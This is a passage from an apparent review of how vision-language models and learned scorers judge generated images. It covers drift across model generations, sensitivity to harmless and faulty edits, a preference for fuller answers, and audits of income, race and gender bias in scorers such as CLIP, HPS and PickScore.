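Kamath and colleagues also argue that Soft-TIFA will drift less, because a small question such as "how many pigs are there?" may be easier to answer about an unfamiliar picture than a question about the whole prompt. To test this, they ran Soft-TIFA and VQAScore on three generations of Qwen VLMs, from August 2024 to September 2025. With VQAScore, each VLM did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones, while Soft-TIFA declined less. Replacing the newest VLM with the oldest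 lowered VQAScore's AUROC by 5.4 points and Soft-TIFA's by 1.5.

This is good evidence about ranking images, which is all that AUROC measures. The scores themselves are less stable. The prompt-level score exceeds the raters' figure by 2.7 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 7.0 for Qwen-Image and 13.6 for Gemini. The atom-level score doesn't show this growth. It is 7.1 points too high for the oldest generator and 1.6 too low for Gemini.

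The geometric mean probably explains much of this. Suppose that, for the attractive picture of pigs in which the sheep does the jumping, the VLM gives 0.95 for "three", 0.98 for "pink", 0.99 for "pigs", 0.10 for "jumping over" and 0.99 for "sheep". The prompt-level score is still 0.62, though a rater would mark the prompt as failed. Even if "jumping over" scored 0.001, the prompt-level score would be 0.25. Better generators produce more of these near misses, so their scores are inflated more. A developer who reads the prompt-level score as the share of correct pictures would therefore overrate the newest generator most, the reverse of GenEval's error.

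The audit also can't show how the recommended judge handles generators released after Qwen3-VL, because all eight it tested came out earlier. Kamath and colleagues warn that a larger shift in generators could affect Soft-TIFA too. Generators have since improved a lot. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored GPT Image 2 at 9.10 out of 10 and Qwen-Image, one of the best generators in the audit, at 2.70.

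### What an average hides

Soft-TIFA underrates the four newest generators on verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", giving them an average of 31.4% where raters give 65.0%. Verbs make up a small part of the benchmark, so the error has little effect on the overall atom-level scores, which are within two points of the raters' scores for these generators. The team found the error only because it had labelled every atom by type.

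The same can happen with the people or places in a picture, for which labels are often missing. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* lists preferences that involve bias as a possible extension of its test.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two judges and compares both with raters on 1,000 pairs of pictures, 20 of which show Nepali kitchens. Judge A agrees with the raters on 90% of pairs, whatever they show. Judge B agrees on 92% of the other 980 pairs but only on half of the Nepali ones, no better than a coin toss. Its overall agreement is

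0.98 × 92% + 0.02 × 50% = 91.2%

so the developer picks B. If B chose the wrong Nepali kitchen every single time, it would still score 90.2% and win.

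## Controlled changes to the input: does the judge look at the image?

When a judge disagrees with raters about two pictures of a kitchen, it may have missed an object, misread the prompt or favoured the brighter picture. Agreement figures don't show which, because two ordinary pictures differ in many ways at once. A controlled test changes one thing in a picture and has the judge score both versions, so a systematic difference between the scores must come from that change.

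Harmless changes to an image, such as slightly brighter light, should leave the score unchanged. Changes that introduce a fault, such as a fourth pig when the prompt asks for three, should lower it. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) calls meeting both requirements selective invariance. A good judge has to pass both tests because a judge that gives every picture the same score passes the first, as it would the bias test in *MJ-BENCH*, and a judge that scores at random will lower the score of a faulty picture nearly half the time. Audits with counterfactual images of people use the same design, changing the person's perceived race or gender.

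In some studies the judge rates a picture against a prompt, as a judge of image generators does, while in others it rates a text about a picture, such as an answer to a question. Results from one task may not hold for the other.

### Harmless changes to a picture

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, had eight VLMs score 500 DALL-E 3 images before and after changes unrelated to the prompt. The judges were four GPT models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, three LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The eight kinds of change adjusted the lighting or framing, retouched faces, or added marks or text to the picture. The team made many of the images from altered prompts, so that most were partly wrong and their scores had room to rise.

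GPT-4.1's average score rose in 26 of 34 combinations of image type and change, usually by less than 10%. GPT-4o's rose in 23 and GPT-4o-mini's in 22, so GPT-4o was no steadier than the smaller model. If the changes had no effect, about 17 of each model's 34 averages would still rise by chance, so 23 is weaker evidence of an effect than it may seem. The largest shifts are harder to attribute to chance, such as the rise in GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 after one change.

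The problem remained when the judge compared two pictures. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, one set of pictures tied with or trailed a second set in four of the five image types, but overtook it after the team altered the first set. Warning the judge to disregard superficial changes only reduced the largest average shift from 10.4% to 10.1%. The shift fell to 7.4% when the judge reasoned step by step.

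This study does not measure how much a judge's score varies when nothing changes, nor does it check that people consider the changes harmless. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) did both in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* for a related task, in which the judge receives a source picture, an editing instruction and the edited result. They applied 13 kinds of change to 1,196 edits or to the way the judge received them. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o with the VIEScore instructions.

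To measure the noise, each judge rated 200 unaltered edits a second time. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings moved by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points out of ten between runs, and Kimi K2.5's by about 0.2. A one-point shift would therefore be strong evidence of bias in Kimi but within Gemini's normal variation. Human annotators and separate VLMs checked whether the changes had damaged the edits. One change, an inset added to the picture, gave mixed results, and the team left it out of the totals.

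The rating for editing quality shifted by more than noise in 34 of 55 combinations of judge and change. Stronger colours never had a clear effect. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture had a larger effect than brightness, borders or any other change to the whole image, and moved Qwen3.5's rating for preserved detail by 1.6 points. That shift may be partly deserved, since a person could also say that a sticker hides some detail. But the same sticker moved Qwen3.5's rating for following the instruction by 1.1 points, even though the annotators had checked that such changes left the edit intact.

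The clearest result comes from swapping the order of two edits, which needs no such check because the images stay the same. Qwen3.5 reversed its choice in 60.9% of pairs after the swap, compared with 10.5% when it judged the same order again. A judge with unsteady ratings isn't necessarily sensitive to order. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the least steady ratings of the five judges but was the least affected by order.

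### Faults in a picture

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using more than 4,000 altered items with 40 kinds of change. They generated a good picture with Gemini 3 Pro Image, had the same model edit a fault into it, and had people confirm that the fault deserved a lower score. They did the same with written answers to questions about pictures, and tested the same four judges on both tasks: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table gives the share of faults the judges missed, from the best judge to the worst.

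| Method | Faults missed in images (%) | Faults missed in text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One output at a time, plain instructions | 46–55 | 32–44 |
| One output at a time, named criteria | 33–47 | 25–33 |
| Two outputs side by side, plain instructions | 32–36 | 13–23 |
| Two outputs side by side, named criteria | 18–26 | 12–16 |
| One output, with the correct one as reference | 22–30 | 15–22 |

With every method, the judges missed more faults in images than in text. The rows are harder to compare with each other because the definition of a miss depends on the method. When a judge scores a single output, a miss is a score that the fault leaves unchanged. When it compares a pair, a miss is any verdict other than a clear choice of the output without the fault. When it has a reference, a miss is a perfect score for the faulty output.

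The first two rows also overstate how well the judges detect faults, because a score change in either direction counts as a detection. Khan and colleagues included edits that people had classed as harmless, which show how often scores change when there is no fault to detect. With plain instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score changed after 53.8% of the faulty edits to images and 45.3% of the harmless ones, a difference of only 8.5 percentage points.

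Side-by-side comparison has much better figures in the table but a similar problem. With named criteria, Gemini chose the sound picture over the faulty one in 82% of cases, but 86% of the harmless edits also affected its verdict. Every altered picture had gone through an image editor, so the judge may partly have been choosing untouched pictures over edited ones. The harmless edits began as attempts to introduce a fault, so some may be borderline, which would make Gemini look worse than it is. Still, the study's advice to prefer side-by-side comparison is based mainly on its figures for faults.

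The judges were worst at spotting physically implausible images, such as one where a shadow falls towards the light, and best at spotting clashes of style, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When judges scored single images by named criteria, a medium reasoning setting worked best, and the highest setting led to more missed faults. Some written rationales mentioned a fault that the score didn't reflect.

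Judges can also prefer a typical-looking picture despite an error in it. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested this with 45,400 pairs of pictures in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. In one case, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond and allows only one small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. CLIP-type scorers, scorers fitted to human choices, question-answering judges and general VLMs often rated the typical but wrong picture at least as high as the correct one. People's judgments followed the prompt more closely.

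Each pair differs in two ways, so a single wrong verdict could come from a preference for cats or from a failure to count branches. Roy and colleagues report that many judges fail specifically when the prompt uses a broad word such as "animal", which suggests that the preference is the cause. They also ruled out the possibility that the wrong pictures were better made, since the correct pictures averaged 76.3 on an automatic measure of image quality and the wrong ones averaged 76.2.

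### Judging text about a picture

The most direct tests of whether a judge uses the image have it rate text. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) gave 26 models 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and an answer to rate from 1 to 10. Five of their nine kinds of change remove the basis for a high score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, doing both, substituting an unrelated question, and substituting an unrelated image. The other four should not affect the score: adding a caption to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task, slightly altering the image's appearance, and writing words from the question on the image.

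If y is the original score, ŷ the score after the change and S the top of the scale, the two measures are

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

Bias-Deviation applies to the destructive changes and measures the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. An answer that falls from 9 to 7 when the image turns black contributes 2/8, or 0.25. Bias-Conformity applies to the harmless changes. An answer that goes from 9 to 8 contributes 1 − 1/8, or 0.88. A high value is good on both, despite the names.

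The two scales have different baselines. A judge that always gives the same score gets a perfect 1 on Bias-Conformity and 0 on Bias-Deviation, which leaves out samples with an original score of 1. A judge that picked whole-number scores at random would get about 0.53 on Bias-Conformity and 0.30 on Bias-Deviation. A Bias-Conformity of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and a Bias-Deviation below 0.30 is very poor.

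| Judge | Black image (Deviation) | Unrelated image (Deviation) | Unrelated question (Deviation) | Altered look (Conformity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Many judges hardly reacted to a wrong image, though almost all reacted to a wrong question. GPT-5.1's result with a black image corresponds to a drop of about 1.5 points for an answer that first scored 9. This doesn't prove that the judge ignores real images, since it might treat a black one as a failed upload and rate the answer on plausibility. The unrelated image is better evidence because it gives the judge a picture that doesn't fit the answer, and GPT-5.1 reached only 0.30 in that test.

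Lee and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from requiring the judges to give a number. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5 mini did so on 17% of samples and Qwen3-VL-8B on 26%, but the overall results changed little. Instructing the judges to inspect the question, image and answer one by one worked somewhat better, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's overall result from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65.

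### The pull of the fuller answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image from a set of paired answers that people had already compared. GPT-4o's agreement with the raters fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. On a second, harder set, it fell from 61.1% to 57.9%. Five other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, lost at most about four points, and two LLaVA models did slightly better without the image on the first set. The image may count for so little partly because judges reward detail.

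A small loss could simply mean that correct answers also tend to be better written. The team therefore sorted the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply with explanations, facts or examples. They defined informativeness bias as

bias = accuracy when raters chose the fuller answer − accuracy when raters rejected it

For GPT-4o on the first set, this is 85.3% − 26.3%, or 59 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 41 points. The overall figure hides the gap because raters rejected the fuller answer in only 32% of pairs:

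0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%

If they had rejected it in half the pairs, GPT-4o's agreement would have been about 56%, not far above a coin toss.

The judge can make this mistake even when it can read the picture correctly. In one example, the question is about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer admits this, and the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the image doesn't show the name. Zou and colleagues give only examples, so how often this happens is unclear.

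Length explains part of the bias. When the team kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 to 45 points. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were fuller, so its preferences as a judge may have influenced the labels. That influence can't explain all of the bias, because Llama and LLaVA-1.6-34B also showed biases of 53 and 60 points.

Their remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge correct the answers before it compares them. Suppose one answer says that a picture shows a Boeing 747. The judge checks this against the image and changes it to "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model can't be confirmed. It then merges the two corrected answers into one reference text and compares the original answers with it. Keeping the valid details from both answers is important because when GPT-4o used a reference it had written from scratch, it rejected correct details that the reference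 lacked, and its agreement with raters dropped by 1.4 points.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's agreement from 66.5% to 75.8% on the first set and from 61.1% to 67.0% on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about six and four points, and weaker models generally gained less because they made poorer corrections. When raters had rejected the fuller answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, so it still chose wrongly in more than half of these cases. The method also increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model. It has no direct counterpart for generated images, because repairing two pictures and merging them is harder for a judge than correcting a sentence.

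### Have stronger models solved it?

Newer models see much better than those in most of these tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception. The two largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A judge has to locate and count objects correctly to check an image against a prompt about three pigs above a sheep.

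The 73% figure describes errors on this test, not in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Their stricter measure is more informative for judging. It counts a group of four closely related questions as solved only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four tries.

| Model | Vision groups solved on every try (%) |
|---|---|
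| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 |

Models are improving quickly, as the two versions of Claude Fable show, but the cheap ones are far behind. This matters because low cost is a main reason for using automatic judges. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

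Both tests measure perception, which is only part of judging. The judge in the park example chose the invented name even though it could read the picture. Better perception would help with missed pigs, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a judge from rewarding detail or changing its choice when two pictures swap places. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still had such problems in Huang and colleagues' tests. How the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models behave as judges under the same conditions is still unknown.

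### From a weakness to a wrong ranking

A controlled test puts the same feature into every picture, but real generators produce it at different rates. Suppose text on a picture raises a judge's score by half a point. If all pictures from two generators contain text, this is a constant bias and their order stays the same. In general, the bias changes the gap between generators A and B by

shift × (share of B's pictures with the feature − share of A's)

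If 6% of B's pictures contain text and 2% of A's do, B gains 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02 points. If the feature is a bright style that B uses in 80% of its pictures and A in 20%, B gains 0.3 points. The artificial change measures only the 0.5-point effect on a picture's score, not how often the feature appears in A's and B's pictures. Huang and colleagues show real examples of four of their features in existing editing benchmarks, so such features do occur, but the examples don't show how often.

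*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect on rankings, though it studies captions. It tested CLIPScore, three other caption scorers and one language-model judge. Turning a picture upside down raised scores by about 6% to 8%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%. In a check of 480 pairs, a majority of annotators accepted both versions in 97% of them. For two captioning systems whose average scores differed by 0.7%, such changes reversed the order in up to 37% of cases. As formally defined, however, this measure counts reversals on single images, and some would cancel out in a leaderboard that averages over many images.

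Changes that cancel out can also hide a problem. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 VLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, label whether a phrase in each of 200 sentences was literal or figurative, and told them to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Yet agreement with people stayed at 54% to 55% with or without a picture. If judges of generated images behave the same way, a ranking based on thousands of pictures might hardly change, but a developer who uses the judge to pick one picture out of four would often get a different one.

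Artificial faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. *VIABLE* (2026) inserted errors into assistance for visually impaired people and found current judges unreliable, but it notes that natural failures may be subtler and more entangled. A generator rarely makes just one isolated mistake. It may draw the right number of pigs but merge two of their legs and leave it unclear which animal is jumping. Catching a single inserted fault doesn't show that a judge can score such a picture.

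## Audits of how judges treat race, gender and income

An audit for group-dependent error checks whether a judge scores pictures of some people or places lower for no good reason. Some of the first evidence on CLIP came from photographs of household objects in rich and poor homes. Later audits looked at race and gender, and at what happens to the person in a picture when a developer uses a judge to improve the image.

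### Refrigerators in rich and poor homes

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries, with monthly household incomes from about $27 to almost $20,000. Each photograph has one or more labels, such as "toothbrush" or "toilet". They put each label into a sentence ("This is a photo of a toilet") and computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the sentence and the photograph, which is CLIPScore without the factor of 2.5.

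*Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives*, the University of Michigan's press release on the study, shows five photographs labelled "refrigerator". A wooden container on a dirt floor scores 0.20, bags of fish on an indoor clothes line 0.21, and stacked clay jugs in a cellar 0.19. A white electric refrigerator scores 0.26 and a built-in one full of food 0.29.

The averages for three versions of CLIP follow the same pattern.

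| Monthly income (US dollars) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| 195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| 694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| 2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The two richer groups score almost the same, so the disadvantage falls mainly on the poorest homes. Across all photographs, the Spearman correlation between income and the ViT-B/32 score is 0.35.

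CLIP's scores lie so close together that a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 changes which pictures rank highest. For each label, Nwatu and colleagues counted the photographs that carried it, took the same number of top-scoring photographs from the whole collection, and checked how many of those carried the label. For "toilet paper", CLIP found 86.5% of the photographs from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Across all labels, it missed more than 86% of the photographs from the poorest quarter.

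Not all of this is CLIP's error. In some poor homes, the "toilet paper" is grass, a leaf or a newspaper, and a person shown only the photograph might not recognize it as toilet paper either. Nwatu and colleagues accept that CLIP is likely to do badly on such cases. But 137 of the 199 labels with photographs from all four income groups showed a similar trend, and most household objects vary less than toilet paper.

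The gap matters most when a developer filters images by a fixed score. CLIP scored about 75% of the photographs from the lowest income range below 0.25. LAION, a large public collection of image-text pairs, used a cut-off of 0.30, which none of the five refrigerator photographs would pass. Real captions usually contain more than one word and may score higher, but the filter would still remove the most pictures from the poorest homes.

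### More data, same gap

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found a similar gap when CLIP had to name the object in a Dollar Street photograph.

The study reports that accuracy fell by 25.7% from high to low incomes, and that most of the other vision models tested had similar drops.

More training data has barely narrowed the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested SigLIP, a later family of models that also learns from image-text pairs, in three sizes and with training sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. In the largest size, going from 1 to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 32.3% to 34.1% for the poorest homes and from 64.5% to 66.1% for the richest, so the gap stayed at about 32 points. Across all nine models,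 the gap was between 29 and 33 points. It shrank clearly only in the smallest size, from 32.5 to 29.0 points.

*STAMP* (2026) compared many vision models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs and found that better model designs improved accuracy for every income group, with larger gains for richer households.

The choice of training data seems to matter more than the amount. *No Filter* (2024) found that training only on English image-text pairs, a common way to improve results on popular benchmarks, disproportionately hurts performance on images from poorer households. It recommends training on pairs in all languages first, then briefly on English pairs, although some trade-off with benchmark performance remains.

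These later studies measure recognition, so they don't show how much a judge's score would change. But the income gap is already present in CLIP and SigLIP, which have had no preference training, so a judge built on either starts with that gap.

### One scene, different people

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of race and gender. One part of it tests how five judges (CLIP, PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and VQAScore) score matched pictures of different people.

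The team used three sets of counterfactual images. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work, including their uniforms and surroundings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and everyday settings. The judges scored each picture against prompts such as "A photo of a nurse" or "A photo of an honest person". The adjectives, both flattering and unflattering, came mainly from two psychological models of stereotypes.

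For each judge, image set and prompt, the team fitted a linear regression:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

The scores were first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the coefficients are comparable between judges. As an invented example, suppose the scores for "a photo of a nurse" average 0.1 for White men, 0.4 for White women, −0.1 for Black men and 0.5 for Black women. With White men as the baseline, β₀ is 0.1, the coefficient for Black is −0.2 and the coefficient for woman is 0.3. Adding these three gives 0.2 for Black women, but their average is 0.5, so the interaction coefficient β₃ is 0.3. This means that women score 0.3 higher than men among White nurses and 0.6 higher among Black nurses.

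Occupations produced the largest gender gaps, especially for the bare faces in CausalFace. Of the 30 prompts with the widest gap, an average of 27.4 per judge named an occupation. Judges tended to score male faces higher for jobs held mostly by men in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, and female faces higher for jobs held mostly by women. Nearly all the exceptions favoured men, whom judges scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs. Abdel Magid and colleagues found no such pattern in favour of women for mostly male jobs.

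CausalFace pictures show a face but nothing that indicates whether the person is, say, a nurse or a firefighter, so the judge's score reflects which faces went with which jobs in its training data. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where the uniform and setting provide evidence of the person's job. Those pictures are closer to what generators produce, so they better indicate the size of the problem in practice.

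A judge's weak preference can have a large effect when a developer uses the judge to pick the best of several outputs. Suppose a generator draws men in 70% of its pictures of an occupation, which matches the real workforce, and the pictures are otherwise equally good. If the judge always scores pictures of men slightly higher, the best of four pictures shows a woman only when all four do, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). The share of men therefore rises from 70% to over 99%.

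For race, the team ranked the pictures within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last for both flattering prompts and unflattering ones such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. This may be the most offensive of the three patterns, but much of the bias would cancel out in an average over all prompts.

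Average ranks show the direction of a preference but not its size. If White people always scored a hundredth of a point higher than everyone else, their average rank would be 1.

### Changing the noise to raise the score

The other half of the audit measures what a judge's preferences do to a picture when a developer uses the score to improve it. It relies on ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the random noise from which the picture starts. The generator draws a picture from the noise, the judge scores it, and the method calculates how a small change to each number in the noise would alter the score:

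new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (λ × score + regularisation term)

The regularisation term limits how much the noise can change. A positive λ raises the score and a negative one lowers it. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated the step 100 times per picture with three fast generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. They replaced VQAScore with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores a picture without using the prompt.

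In one experiment, the prompts named a gender and often a race and an activity, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". None asked for sexual content. A separate classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the team counted every level above "neutral". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of such pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any judge. Bare skin as a share of the visible body also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The 19 points include mild cases, but the examples also show undressing and nudity.

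The second experiment used prompts that named neither race nor gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The team first searched for starting noise that produced a particular kind of person from this prompt, such as an Asian female doctor, and then ran ReNO to see whether the person changed.

The control, Incompression, has no learned judge. It scores only the fine detail in the picture, using the same kind of calculation as JPEG compression. The main text describes it as rewarding fine detail, but the supplement describes it as penalising fine detail. Any change in race under the control must come from the generator, the procedure or errors in the race labels.

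| Score being raised | Non-White images that became White (%) | White images that stayed White (%) | White share of all images afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompression (control) | 19.6 | 90.3 | 61 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19.9 | 63.6 | 44 |
| PickScore | 21.0 | 78.4 | 54 |
| CLIP | 36.2 | 86.6 | 67 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 96.7 | 90 |
| HPS | 89.2 | 99.1 | 95 |

The first column gives equal weight to images that began as Asian, Black and Latino. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and the number of images in each group. For comparison, the White share at the start was 62%.

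In the control, which used no learned judge, about a fifth of the non-White images became White. CLIP's rate of 36.2% is therefore about 17 points above the control, and PickScore's 21.0% is barely above it. ImageReward and HPS are still 57 and 70 points above it.

The last column shows the net change, which the first column can't because images also moved in the other direction. Optimising for PickScore reduced the White share from 62% to 54%, and optimising for the aesthetic predictor reduced it to 44%. The share rose by only five points with CLIP, but rose strongly with the other two judges.

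With PickScore, the race label still changed in 22% of all images, close to CLIP's 24% and well above the control's 12%. About 180 of the 1,114 images first labeled White ended up labeled Black. More than 39% of images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP. Some of these changes may be noise, as in the control.

If HPS favours White people, minimising it should shift images away from them, and it did to some extent. Only 69.3% of images of White people still showed White people afterwards, compared with 94.6% under the control. But about a quarter of images of non-White people also changed to show White people, so much of the change has no consistent direction.

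### How far the measurements can be trusted

The team used CLIP to assign the race labels. They averaged its image features for each group of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and gave each generated picture the label of the most similar average. The team had also used a related CLIP model to find the starting noise, and several of the judges are built on CLIP, so the labels aren't independent of the pictures or the judges.

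The search covered the four races equally, which should have given about 450 images each, but CLIP labelled 1,114 of the starting images as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino. Apparently most of the images meant to show Asian or Latino people were counted as White before ReNO began, either because the search failed or because the labels were wrong. The supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score* acknowledges that the search can fail, particularly for groups that are rare in an occupation.

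Random labelling errors can't explain the 70-point gap between HPS and the control, but a systematic error might explain part of it. For instance, if HPS scored brighter pictures higher, optimising for it could move CLIP's features towards the White portraits even when a person would see the same face in better light. The team tried labels based on skin tone and found them highly sensitive to lighting, but their example pictures show visible changes in the people themselves. People could label a few hundred images from before and after optimisation to measure how much of the shift is real.

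The counterfactual images have a different weakness, which is that they also differ in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds, as Abdel Magid and colleagues point out. They are also synthetic, so if the model that made them draws White faces more cleanly than Asian ones, an unbiased judge of image quality would rank the White faces higher. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four image scorers, gives this kind of alternative explanation in its title.

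Uneven image quality would explain why HPS and ImageReward rank White people first whatever the prompt. It can't explain why VQAScore ranked the same pictures higher or lower depending on whether the adjective was positive, or why gender gaps follow the labour market. Uneven quality could also contribute to the result of the noise experiment, since images of White doctors would most easily get a high score if the generator draws them best. PickScore is evidence against this being the full explanation, because it was also trained on people's choices, yet the White share fell.

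The strength of the optimisation also varied between judges. The team used ReNO's default weights, which were 5.0 for HPS, 1.0 for ImageReward, 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP. These weights partly compensate for the judges' different score scales, but they don't guarantee that each judge had an equal influence on the images.

The three generators are small by current standards and generate each image in a single step. Newer ones also have demographic skews. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They found that Imagen overrepresented White people the most and produced lighter, more uniform skin tones. They didn't test judges, so their audit can't show whether a reward model contributed.

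The judges are also old, and none is a general VLM prompted for a score. The closest evidence comes from a different task. *AesBiasBench* (2025) had VLMs predict how people of a given age, gender or education would respond to an image, and found that most VLMs' predictions differed substantially by identity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and those with less education. This bias concerns the viewer, and it matters to developers who ask a VLM to rate images on behalf of a particular audience. It is unknown whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 would favour White faces in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

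### Pretraining or preference data?

Because HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP base, a bias that came only from pretraining should appear in both. In the noise experiment, the White share rose by 33 points with HPSv2 and fell by 8 with PickScore, while plain CLIP was in between. Fine-tuning on human choices therefore seems to affect the bias a great deal. ImageReward's result supports this, since it was close to HPSv2's even though ImageReward starts from BLIP.

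This explanation also fits sexualised images, which PickScore increased more than plain CLIP did. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data, so sexual images were among those the raters could choose.

But besides their raters and training settings, HPS and PickScore also differ in their prompts, the generators that made the pictures and the weight each has in ReNO. The raters' choices may have involved no racial preference. If the White people in a dataset appeared in better pictures, a scorer could still learn to associate White people with better pictures.

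In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined these stages separately and in order: the human choices, the reward models trained on them, and the video generators tuned with those reward models.

The analysis of human choices used pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, people preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18. Neither count is decisive. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about half the time.

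White people appeared in 43% of the preferred images in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a preference for White people, but it could equally reflect how often White people appeared in the images raters had to choose from. Comparing these shares with those among rejected images would distinguish between these explanations.

To test the reward models, the team used the image generator FLUX to generate pictures of men and women of seven ethnic groups in 42 activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. Each judge scored the pictures against a prompt that left out gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". The gap in the table is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The other columns show results for a video generator after tuning with each judge.

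| Judge used for tuning | Judge's gap, men minus women | Men in the videos (%) | White people in the videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | 89 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96 | 87 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 | 93 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 | 88 |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98 | – |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65 | – |

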